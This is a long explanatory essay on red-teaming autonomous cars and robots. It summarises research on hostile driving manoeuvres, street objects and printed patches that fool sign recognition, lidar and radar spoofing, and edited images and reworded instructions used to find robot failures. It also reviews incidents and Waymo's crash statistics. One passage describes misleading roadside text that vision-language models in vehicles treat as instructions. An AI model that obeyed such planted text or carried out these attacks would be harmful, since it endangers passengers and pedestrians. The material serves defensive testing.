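Making the car bolder would be unacceptable because it would sometimes have to drive at people. A company can instead shorten the delay, for instance by having the car reverse or turn around when the way behind is clear. It can also try to deter interference by recording it and pressing charges, although this did little in Denver, where prosecutors saw no crime.

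### Hostile driving within the law

A hostile driver can make another car crash and still look innocent. The adversarial agents in simulated traffic mostly represent careless drivers, who don't plan for what happens afterwards. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2023 paper from Purdue University, Song, Ozmen and colleagues simulated attackers who do plan for it. The attacker's car had to obey traffic signals, stay on the correct side of the road and avoid hitting anyone, while causing the victim's car to break a safety rule.

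In 14 driving scenes, the search found 219 such attacks on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program, and 122 on Autoware. Many were close variants, and grouping them left 28 distinct attacks. Of the 341, 73.3% ended with the victim's car hitting something, most often a third vehicle. That percentage covers only attacks already found to work, so it does not measure an attacker's chance of success. The simulated attacker also knew which software the victim was running.

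In one case, the attacker's car blocked openpilot's view of a bend for about a second. The program kept only a short history of camera images, so when the attacker's car moved away, it failed to recognize the bend and drove straight on into a concrete wall. A human driver would have seen the bend earlier and remembered it. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar weakness, because it discarded its record of the pedestrian's movement whenever it reclassified her.

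Members of the Purdue group then worked with researchers from the University of California, Santa Cruz, on a project hosted by a transport security centre at Clemson University. In *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries*, Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues (2025) turned driving rules into logical statements that a program can check. One example requires the car to eventually stop before a crosswalk whenever a pedestrian is on it. This rule sets no deadline for stopping, so a real test would need a stricter version.

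Celik and colleagues designed their search method to return many different attacks instead of only the most severe. This suits a red team, because a developer who blocks the worst attack may leave others open. But they give no success rates against driving software, and they compared their improved search with other methods on a grid puzzle, a statistical exercise and a simulated robot arm.

They also write that, as far as they know, developers do not test for malicious physical interaction, such as cones on the hood or hostile manoeuvres. Companies may run such tests without publishing them, but Waymo had known about cones for three years when the Denver man started using them. Celik and colleagues warn that a manoeuvre that works could spread in the same way, as people around the world copy it against every car that runs the vulnerable software.

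### Boxes, bicycles and bins

Some unaltered objects mislead driving software. CleanTechnica's *UCI Researchers* (2022) describes tests at the University of California, Irvine, in which cardboard boxes and bicycles at the roadside made Apollo and Autoware stop permanently on empty roads and at intersections. Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student there, told NPR that developers make the software as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be serious.

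*Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested Apollo in a simulator using only bins, benches, trees and other street objects, placed according to official and company guidelines. A program rearranged the objects until Apollo broke a traffic law, and it found violations of 15 of the 24 testable laws. Usually Apollo hesitated or failed to move. In one case, an innocuous arrangement of bins overloaded its perception system, which mistook a red light for green.

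A refuse crew could create such a layout by accident, so these tests are as useful for finding unknown hazards as for preparing against attackers. They also show that an attack can be hard to recognise from its appearance, since an investigator who arrived after the crash would find bins in permitted places.

### Altered signs and four commercial cars

Researchers have known since at least 2017 that printed patterns can stop computer-vision software from recognizing a traffic sign. Most tests used academic software, but *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. It covered only one system, so it showed little about how vulnerable other cars were.

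*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024; presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025) tested three published methods of hiding a sign from recognition software with printed patches, using four 2023 and 2024 cars from leading brands. Car makers keep their software secret, so the researchers designed each patch to fool a publicly available recognition program, then tested whether it also fooled the cars.

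The group used two such programs and two signs, a stop sign and a 25-mile-per-hour limit. One car recognized both signs and the others only one each, which gave 30 combinations of method, program, car and sign. It ran each combination three times, driving at 5 miles per hour on an empty rooftop car park in afternoon sun. It counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the sign to its driver when it should have.

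| Car and sign | Combinations tested | Combinations that worked | Did the car remember a sign that had gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 1, stop sign | 6 | 0 | No |
| Car 2, stop sign | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| Car 2, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 3, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| Car 4, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs and the rest never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. In the original papers, the patches had an average success rate of 51.6% against academic programs other than those they were designed for. The cars recognized the unaltered signs every time.

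Wang and colleagues think memory may be a major reason for the difference. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. A fake sign therefore has to work only once on such a car, while a patch that hides a real sign has to work at every moment when the car might detect it.

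Suppose that a car has m separate chances to detect a sign, and that an attack works with probability x at each, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = x^m

chance of planting a fake one = 1 − (1 − x)^m

With x at 50% and five chances, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and planting about 97%. A test that averaged over all camera images would rate both attacks at 50%. When Wang and colleagues applied a more detailed version of these formulas to the three hiding methods on academic programs, the average success rate fell from 39.1% to 12.6%.

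Memory does not explain Wang and colleagues' results on the real cars very well, though. Car 1 had no memory for stop signs and resisted all six combinations, while car 2 remembered stop signs and was the only one they fooled. Differences between the academic programs and the cars' own software may matter more, but they can't settle this because they had no access to that software.

Three runs per combination is also a small sample. By the formula used earlier for miles without a failure, an attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. Wang and colleagues argue that each run already gives the car several chances to detect the sign, so more runs would probably give the same result. That is reasonable for a sunny rooftop at 5 miles per hour, but the runs provide no evidence about how the attack would perform at dusk or on a wet road at 35 miles per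 hour.

The cars in this study only show detected signs to a human driver, so the 6.67% figure doesn't apply to robotaxis. The formulas suggest that fake signs deserve more attention, because the memory that protects a car when a real sign is hidden also retains fake signs. The study didn't test fake signs on the four cars.

### False signals and misleading words

Attackers can also interfere with what a sensor receives. *You Can't See Me* describes a lidar attack, invisible to the human eye, that removes real obstacles from the data before the detection software processes it. The attack worked against three obstacle detectors, including those of Apollo and Autoware. MadRadar, described in Live Science's *MadRadar hack can make self-driving cars 'hallucinate' imaginary vehicles*, makes a car's radar report vehicles that don't exist. Radar frequency and timing vary from car to car, partly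 as a protection, but MadRadar can measure the targeted radar's settings.

Hiding an obstacle from a vehicle's sensors can lead to a collision, and making them detect one that isn't there can cause a sudden stop or swerve. Both attacks take equipment and expertise. The people who attacked robotaxis in San Francisco and Denver needed neither, so a developer with limited time should probably address interference with traffic cones first.

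Misleading text is a newer problem. Some experimental vehicles and robots use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text together and can choose an action. The model also reads any writing the camera sees. In 2025 and 2026, researchers placed misleading text near these systems and found that a model could treat it as an instruction. This can work even if the model reads every word correctly, so a better camera would not prevent it. A patch on a stop sign, by comparison, works by disrupting recognition of the sign.

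The model has to distinguish text it should follow from text it should ignore. This is difficult because a handwritten "road closed" board may be genuine. A model that ignored all text would resist the attack but would also drive into the closed road. Testers can run the same scene with no text, irrelevant text, a genuine temporary sign and a misleading one, then compare what the vehicle does. A cautious designer might let unverified text make the vehicle slow down or stop, but never let it override another reason to stop. This would prevent the worst outcomes, although someone could still stop the vehicle with a fake cardboard sign.

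### Cross-checks and maps

Most defences compare one source of information with another. If the radar detects a truck but the cameras and lidar do not, the software can treat the radar reading as suspect. But multiple sensors do not guarantee safety. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work in which a specially shaped traffic cone fooled both camera and lidar detectors. Red teams should therefore corrupt the sensors one at a time and then in pairs, and check whether the software detects the problem and how it responds.

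A stored map can defeat a patch on a stop sign, because the map already records the sign. But maps are sometimes wrong or out of date, as Cruise's map was about the edge of the lane. A sensible rule lets the map add a stop sign that the cameras miss, but not overrule one that they detect. Testers can check this by removing signs from the map and from the road in separate tests.

Under these rules, the car acts on the more cautious reading when the sources disagree. It will therefore sometimes stop for a sign or a truck that isn't real, which may be what an attacker wanted.

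### When stopping is the hazard

In November 2026 a Waymo car stopped on light-rail tracks in San Diego just as the barriers came down around it. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu*, a Bosnian news report, says the two passengers got out and the empty car then reversed through a barrier. Breaking the barrier was clearly better than staying on the tracks, and nobody was hurt. No one had attacked the car, and the transit agency was still investigating why it had stopped there.

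Stopping can also endanger people nowhere near the car. During San Francisco's fireworks on 4 July 2026, driverless cars got stuck in traffic lanes and brought key streets to a standstill, according to a letter from Mayor Daniel Lurie that Barmann quotes. The same thing had happened during the power cut seven months earlier. Lurie wanted Waymo to "prove it before you deploy it" when it came to major traffic problems. Waymo replied that it had served other big events successfully, including the Super Bowl. Uber, a competitor, also blamed Waymo for the gridlock.

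A car that has to stop should first check where it would stop. Rail tracks, fire station exits and the middle of a junction are bad places to stop, and a map can mark them. The car should clear the tracks before it stops to wait for help, even if it is unsure about a sign or a sensor. An attacker who can make a car stop may also be able to choose the place, so testers should trigger the stop at the worst points on a route as well as on a quiet street.

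Deciding whether to drive away is harder when people are close to the car. After the Cruise crash, the car should have stayed still because a person was under it, whereas in Watson's case leaving may have been the right response. A car surrounded by attackers can't always detect whether one of them has fallen beneath it, so moving to prevent an assault could kill someone. It should drive away slowly, and only if its sensors can account for everyone nearby and one direction is clear. Otherwise it should keep the doors locked, sound the horn and call the police.

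Developers can rehearse such an attack on a closed track with a volunteer inside the car, actors around it and a soft dummy that sometimes ends up under the bumper. The test should include the remote assistance staff, because a rider under attack needs to reach them within seconds. California already requires companies to answer emergency officials within 30 seconds, and a similar limit for answering riders would be reasonable.

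The connection to those staff needs protection too. An attacker impersonating a remote worker might tell a car that a closed road is open, and a forged emergency order could clear a fleet out of a district. Encryption and identity checks make this harder, but a caller who claims to be a police officer can also deceive the staff. A red team should test both kinds of attack. It should also cut the mobile connection halfway through a staged attack, because the car then has to decide on its own whether to stay or drive away.

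## Robots in unfamiliar surroundings

A car does one job, and almost any contact on the way means something has gone wrong, whereas a robot arm has to touch things to be useful. The arm's user may ask it to close a drawer and then to clear a table with a knife on it, so testers have to define success and harm separately for each task. A sidewalk delivery robot has a single job but does it among pedestrians, where there are no lanes and few rules about who goes first. A legged robot may not be able to stop safely, because it can fall over if someone cuts its power.

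People who test robots also have few shared statistics to compare their results with, whereas authorities have counted car crashes for decades. The UN approval rules for automated driving cover road vehicles, so developers of other robots largely choose their own test conditions.

### Editing what the robot sees

A policy is the software that turns a robot's camera images into movements. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) studied policies that had learned to grasp objects from more than 3,000 demonstrations. In normal conditions, one of them succeeded about 65% of the time. Changing the height of the table by a few centimetres cut this to about 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. An engineer could easily have guessed the opposite, since the demonstrations already included objects in different positions.

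The group, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, built a program called RoboART to find such weaknesses without moving the arm. It starts with photographs from the beginning of normal runs. An image generator makes four edited versions of each photograph, following a written instruction such as "add a person near the table". A vision-language model then picks the best version or rejects all four.

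RoboART then measures how unfamiliar each edited image is to the policy. For every image, the policy calculates a long list of numbers, called an embedding, on which it bases its movements. The program compares the embedding of the edited image with those of normal training images:

unfamiliarity = average of (1 − cos θ) over the k most similar training images

Here θ is the angle between two embeddings, so identical embeddings score zero. In the main experiments, k was 5 for one policy and 10 for the other.

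The last step turns these scores into a success rate. The policy fails about 35% of the time in normal conditions, so RoboART sets a threshold that about 35% of normal images exceed. It then assumes that the same threshold separates success from failure in altered conditions:

predicted success = 1 − share of edited images above the threshold

If 90 of 100 images with a raised table exceeded the threshold, the predicted success rate would be 10%. The threshold guarantees a roughly correct prediction only in normal conditions, because a policy may cope with an unfamiliar image or fail on a familiar one. The predictions therefore needed checking on a real robot arm.

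### Predictions against 500 real trials

Majumdar and colleagues tested two robot policies under twelve altered conditions. The hybrid policy plans a path to the target object and uses learned movements for the rest of the task, while the other uses learned movements throughout. Three conditions changed the colour of the light, three changed the colour of the table surface, four added a distracting object (a black trash can, a white trash can, a laptop or a candle), one added a person, and one changed the table's height. The team ran at least 20 trials of each policy in each condition, more than 500 in total.

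| | Hybrid policy | Fully learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between predicted and measured success | 10 percentage points | 19 percentage points |
| Agreement on which conditions are worst (1 is perfect) | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Average gap using real photographs instead of edited ones | 20 percentage points | 21 percentage points |

Majumdar and colleagues consider a 19-point gap roughly within the noise of a success rate measured in 20 trials, which is generous. If the true rate is 50%, a rate measured in 20 trials is off by about 9 points on average. The 10-point gap is therefore close to the best this experiment could show, but the 19-point gap is about twice what noise in the trials would explain.

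Real photographs of the altered conditions did not improve the predictions, so unrealistic editing was probably not the main source of error. This comparison is rough, though, because it used only about 20 real photographs per condition instead of 100 edited ones.

A developer deciding what to fix first mostly needs the ranking of conditions. The group took the three conditions in which the hybrid policy was predicted to perform worst: blue light, a blue table surface and a changed table height. They recorded about an hour of new demonstrations in each and trained the policy further. Its success rate in those conditions rose by a factor of two to seven. It also rose by a factor of two to five under other colours of light and table, for which they had recorded no new demonstrations.

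These factors are large partly because the policy's initial success rate was so low. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time can improve sevenfold, but one that succeeds 65% of the time cannot double its success rate. The experiment also had no comparison policy trained on as much data from randomly chosen conditions, so some of the gain may come from more varied data, regardless of RoboART's predictions.

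RoboART can detect only changes that show up in an image. A full can and an empty one may look identical, and the program would give them the same score even if the gripper dropped the full one every time. The image edits are also flawed, since coloured light leaves the shadows unchanged and an added object may have different shapes in the overhead and wrist views. People chose the twelve conditions, so the method ranks hazards somebody has already thought of and does little to find unknown ones. Majumdar and colleagues suggest repeating the search around the worst conditions, which would help somewhat.

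### Instructions that break a policy

In *Embodied Red Teaming for Auditing Robotic Foundation Models*, Karnik, Hong and colleagues (2024) varied a robot's instructions rather than its surroundings. They gave GPT-4o, a vision-language model, a picture of the scene and a short task name, and had it write instructions that a user might plausibly give. In each round, it generated five sets of instructions, and the program kept the most varied set. A simulated robot then tried each instruction. The program included the ones the robot failed as examples in the next request, so that later rounds concentrated on the robot's weaknesses.

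| Simulated test | Policy | Success with original instructions | Success with generated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALVIN, 27 tasks | 3D-Diffuser | 90% | 53% |
| RLBench, 18 tasks | 3D-Diffuser | 79% | 3% |
| Picking up a Coke can | OpenVLA | 76% | 30.8% |

The failures followed no clear pattern. OpenVLA picked up the can when told to "grip the can gently and lift it off the surface" but failed when told to "use your gripper to gently grasp the can", so a user could not tell which phrases to avoid. A second policy, GR-1, often failed on the same instructions as 3D-Diffuser, so a developer could reuse them to test other robots.

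Faulty instructions may have caused some of the failures. For a task that involved pushing something into a drawer, one generated instruction told the robot to identify the drawer and open it fully, so a robot that did exactly this would have failed the test. As with simulated crashes, someone has to check that a failure was avoidable before counting it. The drop to 3% is too large for a few bad instructions to explain, but the exact figures should be treated with some caution.

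Karnik and colleagues report that in some runs the robot knocked objects off the table, even after a harmless request such as turning a blue object by 10 degrees and keeping it in place. A filter that blocks dangerous requests would not prevent an accident like that. They give examples of these accidents but do not say how often they happened.

### Rehearsing in generated video

A world model predicts what a robot's cameras would show if the robot made a given movement. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made one by training the company's Veo 2 video generator on recordings of robots. The robot's control policy receives a starting image from each of four cameras and chooses its next movements. The world model generates video of the result, and the policy uses that video to choose again. This method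 can follow an entire attempt of up to eight seconds, whereas RoboART evaluates a policy by its response to the first image. People then watch the video and decide whether the robot succeeded.

The group compared the world model's predictions with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots, using eight versions of a policy and five tasks, such as putting grapes into a compartment of a box. The model ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved, so its results are more useful for choosing between policies than for estimating how often one will fail.

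For the strongest policy, it also predicted that stray soft toys would matter least, a coloured cloth behind the objects would matter more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up would matter most. Real trials confirmed this order. The videos also helped to explain the failures, whereas RoboART would have produced only a low number. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, an object it knew from training.

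For the safety tests, Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with a hazard that the robot could avoid only by considering the picture and the instruction together. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with a pair of scissors still inside when told to close it. They rebuilt these scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

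This is good evidence that the method can find real failures before anyone risks a hand injury. But the group published only examples. It did not report how often the predicted failures recurred on the real robot, or how many dangerous scenes the world model wrongly showed as safe. The model also has a known weakness in simulating contact. In one video, a new object appeared out of nowhere while the gripper was handling another.

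### Force, friction and balance

A video of a gripper touching a hand looks much the same whether the contact is light or hard enough to break a finger. Neither RoboART nor the world model calculates a force that a tester could check. The simulators that Karnik and colleagues used do model physical contact, but they rely on friction and weight values that someone entered and that may be inaccurate.

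Anything that depends on force still has to be tested with real objects. A tester can put weights inside identical cans, wet a handle, or fit a dummy hand with pressure sensors, and let the arm make the mistake shown in the predicted video. ISO has safety standards for industrial robots (ISO 10218) and personal care robots (ISO 13482), and its specification ISO/TS 15066 limits the force and pressure of contact between robots and people who share a workspace. Such limits could serve as the pass mark for tests with the dummy hand, but they do not provide a standard set of unfamiliar kitchens and oddly worded requests that every robot has to handle.

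Even a safety device can create unforeseen conditions for a legged robot. DCNews' *Un robot de livrări a provocat un accident de autobuz* describes a demonstration at which H1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, began to thrash about in front of an audience. The organisers blamed a safety cable attached near the robot's head, saying that the cable's pull upset balance software designed for a robot that could move freely. This is a second-hand account of their explanation, but it suggests a simple test in which testers pull on the cable from different directions before letting anyone stand nearby.

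### The bus crash in Tallinn

At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, a delivery robot made by Starship Technologies drove onto a crosswalk in central Tallinn, Estonia, on a red light and into the path of a city bus. The driver braked hard, and passengers fell. The bus company said up to nine were injured, according to Infobae's *Un robot de reparto pasó un semáforo en rojo, chocó un autobús* (2026). ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety* reports that none of them asked for an ambulance at the time, but one later complained of a health problem.

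In this crash, the robot was the initiator and the bus driver was the responder. The robot did not touch any of the people reported injured. A small robot moving at walking pace can do only limited damage by hitting someone, but it can still cause a bus full of standing passengers to brake. A test that measures only the force of the robot's impacts would miss this risk.

El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene* lists several possible causes given by Starship's chief operating officer, Pepe Aaviksoo. It was dark, and a lit billboard stood behind the traffic lights. The pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up from the robot's position, and its light sensor was not working properly. Aaviksoo added that the robot may also have crossed because no vehicles were approaching it. If so, the software treated an apparently empty road as a reason to go when it could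 not read the signal reliably, and like Uber's and Cruise's software, it assumed the less dangerous of the possible situations. Waiting for the next green light would have delayed the delivery by a minute.

Aaviksoo said in Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026), a report from the news agency dpa, that Starship's robots had already passed this junction more than 4,000 times. By the earlier formula, 4,000 crossings without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,300. Many of those crossings may also have been in daylight with a working light sensor. Image editing of the kind RoboART uses could have put billboards behind the signals in thousands of recorded images, at every hour of the day. Testers would also have had to disable the light sensor in the same runs, because the crash apparently involved both a poor view and an equipment fault.

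### After the impact

The bus company said that the robot drove away. Aaviksoo disputed this, telling ERR News that the robot had contacted Starship's office, that staff there had moved it off the road, and that it had then waited at the kerb for about ten minutes. These staff can take control of a robot, which goes further than the remote assistance that robotaxi companies use. They do not watch each robot constantly, which Aaviksoo said would not be "physically possible or economically sustainable" with several thousand robots in service.

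Estonian rules require a delivery robot to give way and to cross a road only when it is safe. After a crash, the operator must make sure that the robot stops and poses no further danger, and must call the emergency services if it can tell, for instance from a camera, that someone is hurt. Starship's staff concluded that the situation was clear because the bus had left and there were no rescue vehicles. A camera on a knee-high robot is unlikely to show passengers on the floor of a bus, so the company would do better to ask the bus operator than to rely on the camera.

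Starship promised software updates and changed its delivery routes to avoid the junction while it investigated, according to *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026), a Russian news report. The new routes removed one junction from the ODD, but until the software changes, the robots could make the same mistake at any other crossing with a bright sign behind the signals.

### Glass, rails and people on the sidewalk

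In March 2026, two delivery robots from different companies broke the glass of Chicago bus shelters within three days. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* describes security video of a Serve Robotics robot rolling straight into a side panel. The second robot belonged to Coco Robotics, which said this was its first such collision in more than a million miles. Nobody was hurt. Coco promised to pay for the repair, according to Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*, and both companies said they were investigating.

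Neither company gave a cause in these reports. Transparent glass is an obvious possible cause, since a camera may record the street behind a panel more clearly than the panel. Developers can expect bus shelters on city sidewalks and can test for them in a yard with a few glass panels, clean and dirty, at different angles and times of day.

Two months earlier, a Coco robot had stopped on a railway line in Miami, where a train hit and destroyed it, according to ZDNet Korea's *배송 로봇, 도심 한복판서 ‘충돌’…반복 사고에 안전성 논란*. Whatever the problem was, stopping on the tracks was the wrong response, as it was for the Waymo car on the light-rail tracks in San Diego.

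Chicago continued its trial after the broken shelters. The mayor said the pilot programme was meant to evaluate the robots and find areas for improvement. The programme runs until May 2027 unless the city council acts. In February, Alderman Daniel La Spata had already proposed a ban in his own ward.

In a lawsuit, Trudy Perez, a parking attendant at Arizona State University, alleges that a Starship robot suddenly reversed into her in September 2023 and knocked her down. She was 73 at the time. Arizona law requires the operator of such a robot to have someone who actively monitors it and can take physical control, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Robot delivery gone wrong*. If the court reads "actively" strictly, the requirement will be hard to reconcile with Aaviksoo's remark about the cost of constant monitoring. Starship disputes liability and argues that Perez contributed to her own injuries,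 according to the Serbian news report *Robot nije stao ni nakon pada žene* in Kurir. No court has yet ruled on what happened.

Reversing is simple to test. A person walks close behind a stopped robot, sometimes pushing a pram or using a cane, and the robot must not move until the space is clear. Testers should include people who are hard to detect because they are low to the ground, such as a crouching child.

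Obstruction may be the more common problem for wheelchair users. Next City's *Could delivery robots help pay for better city sidewalks?* reports critics' complaints that the robots block people with wheelchairs and other mobility devices, and describes two robots in Miami that met head-on and stood still until one backed out. A pedestrian can step into the road to get around them, but a wheelchair user may have to go back to the last curb ramp. A useful test would put a wheelchair and a robot at opposite ends of the narrowest sidewalk in the service area and require the robot to retreat, even when a second robot is waiting behind it.

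### What nobody has counted

When ERR News made inquiries following the Tallinn collision, Estonia's traffic accident register contained no crashes in which a delivery robot had caused casualties. Maria Pashkevich, head of road safety at the country's Transport Administration, said some incidents may never have reached the police. The lack of recorded casualties is therefore weak evidence that the robots are safe.

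The companies' own totals don't show how safe the robots are. Starship reports 11 million deliveries and 24 million kilometres in seven countries, and Coco reports a million miles, but the statements with these figures omit how many people the robots have hit and how often staff had to take control. It is also unclear what the robots should be compared with, since the same meal could otherwise arrive by car, by bicycle or on foot.

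Santa Monica receives few complaints about the 50 to 100 robots Coco runs there, according to the manager of the city's programme. But people can complain only if they know whom to call, and a wheelchair user who turned back because a robot blocked the sidewalk has no crash to report. City officials have been meeting to discuss what data to require, and Next City reports that sidewalk robot companies have been more willing to share data than robotaxi companies such as Waymo. Cities could start by asking for the distance driven, every contact with a person, and every time a robot blocked a sidewalk for more than a few seconds. The robots' cameras should already record these blockages.

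## Crash rates on public roads

Unlike the delivery robot companies, Waymo publishes both how far its driverless cars have driven and which crashes they had. Researchers can use these figures to start checking whether a car that does well in tests also crashes less often in traffic.

### What a test score can predict

Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing doesn't account for how often each scenario occurs, so a release that fails half as many scenarios as the previous one might have half as many crashes on the road, or almost as many. Feng and colleagues' reweighted simulation estimates a crash rate, but only for simulated traffic.

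Test scores can't be compared with crash rates across companies or software releases, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage and it pools all its releases into one record. Waymo says, correctly, that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics. In the first half of 2026, its cars drove roughly 15 million miles a month and, at their usual rate, would have had about ten injury crashes in that distance. A release whose true average was anywhere from 5 to 18 a month could have ten in a given month by chance. Comparing types of crash is more informative than comparing releases, because some types depend on the skills that Waymo tests and others don't.

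### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo's latest data cover 271.3 million driverless miles on surface streets up to the end of June 2026. This includes 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The table compares the crashes on those miles with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the first three rows were calculated from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals are approximate and don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

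| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% | 64% to 92% |

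Potter reports that Waymo was still quoting the 95% and 82% figures in November 2026. The 82% figure, for all injuries, is more reliable because it is based on 183 crashes, while the 95% figure is based on three. A fleet that has had three serious crashes could average anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 such crashes over the same distance in the long run.

Waymo's previous year-end data, for 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, also imply three serious crashes, so the fleet drove about 100 million more miles without adding a serious crash to the count. At the earlier rate, it would have had nearly two more, with about a one in six chance of having none. The count may still rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if the police report does, and it marks a case as "unknown" when it can't get the report before publication. Two late additions would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

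### Which drivers and which streets

Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including those who are drunk or looking at their phones. This is the right comparison for estimating how replacing ordinary driving with Waymo's cars would change the number of people hurt, but it is a much easier standard to meet than NIEON, the attentive driver in Waymo's tests. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for such a driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and watching the road.

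Critics also object that the human fleet includes many old cars without automatic emergency braking, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, partly answered this objection by analyzing insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims in this analysis than the overall driving population, and 90% fewer than people in recent cars with modern driver assistance. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

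The choice of streets has a larger effect. People crash more often per mile in a dense city centre than in a suburb, and Waymo's customers mostly want rides in the denser areas. Waymo therefore adjusts the human rate to match where its cars drive:

human benchmark = the sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area) × (human crash rate in the area)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people have 8 crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their average is 3.2. The human benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that drives 80% of its miles in the centre would be 6.8, more than twice as high, even though the human crash rate in each area is the same.

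The adjustment is fair in principle, since a plain average would penalize Waymo for driving on difficult streets. But it requires an estimate of how much people drive in each small area, and the available figures are annual averages, so Waymo can't use them to adjust for time of day, even though crash rates are generally higher late at night.

NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded number of human injury crashes by 0.68. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 74%. Waymo does not make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage on those measures.

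### An independent count

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), accounted for missing reports by removing minor crashes from the robotaxi figures instead of adjusting the human figures. They read the federal crash reports for July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

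Removing duplicates reduced 1,692 reports to 977 incidents. The researchers then excluded incidents that took place off public roads, were not really crashes or happened while a person was driving, which left 736. They judged that a person would or might have reported 159 of these (22%). Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of the 159, over about 50 million miles. This is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same urban areas (95% interval 60% to 75%).

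The judgements are subjective, and companies had blacked out parts of nearly all the crash descriptions. Reassuringly, the federal data mentioned police involvement more often in crashes that the researchers considered reportable (68%) than in doubtful ones (42%) or the rest (16%). The researchers did their analysis independently of Waymo, but the company supplied both the mileage and the crash reports.

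Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. The agreement is encouraging but partly a coincidence, because the two estimates use different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. Applying Waymo's correction for missing reports raises the 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from geography, since Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive.

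Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 90% below its benchmark but only about 64% below the corrected IIHS rate. The size of the advantage therefore depends heavily on how the comparison area is defined. For reportable crashes of all severities, Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of just 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one, but that comparison is based on two crashes.

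The two records also differ on cyclists. Waymo reports 86% fewer injury crashes with cyclists than human drivers have, while Teoh and colleagues found a rate 19% higher than for human drivers. The higher rate is based on three crashes, and its interval runs from 62% lower to more than three times as high, so Waymo's larger and more recent sample is better evidence.

### Who hits whom

Waymo counts every crash in which its car makes contact, regardless of fault. Teoh and colleagues judged that a Waymo car was the main contributor in 5 of the 64 reportable crashes and possibly in another 5. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a review of 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light.

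Waymo tests on the track and in simulation how well its cars avoid other people's mistakes, and rear-end crashes help separate that skill from not being at fault. In a rear-end crash between two cars, one strikes and the other is struck, so over time an average driver is in each position equally often. A car that never struck anyone but was no better than average at avoiding being struck would have half as many of these crashes. Waymo had 88 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 169, a reduction of 48%. Its cars hardly ever run into the vehicle in front, but other drivers run into them about as often as into anyone else. The IIHS figures fit this, with 91% fewer crashes as the striking car and 40% fewer as the struck one, though the 40% difference is small enough to be chance.

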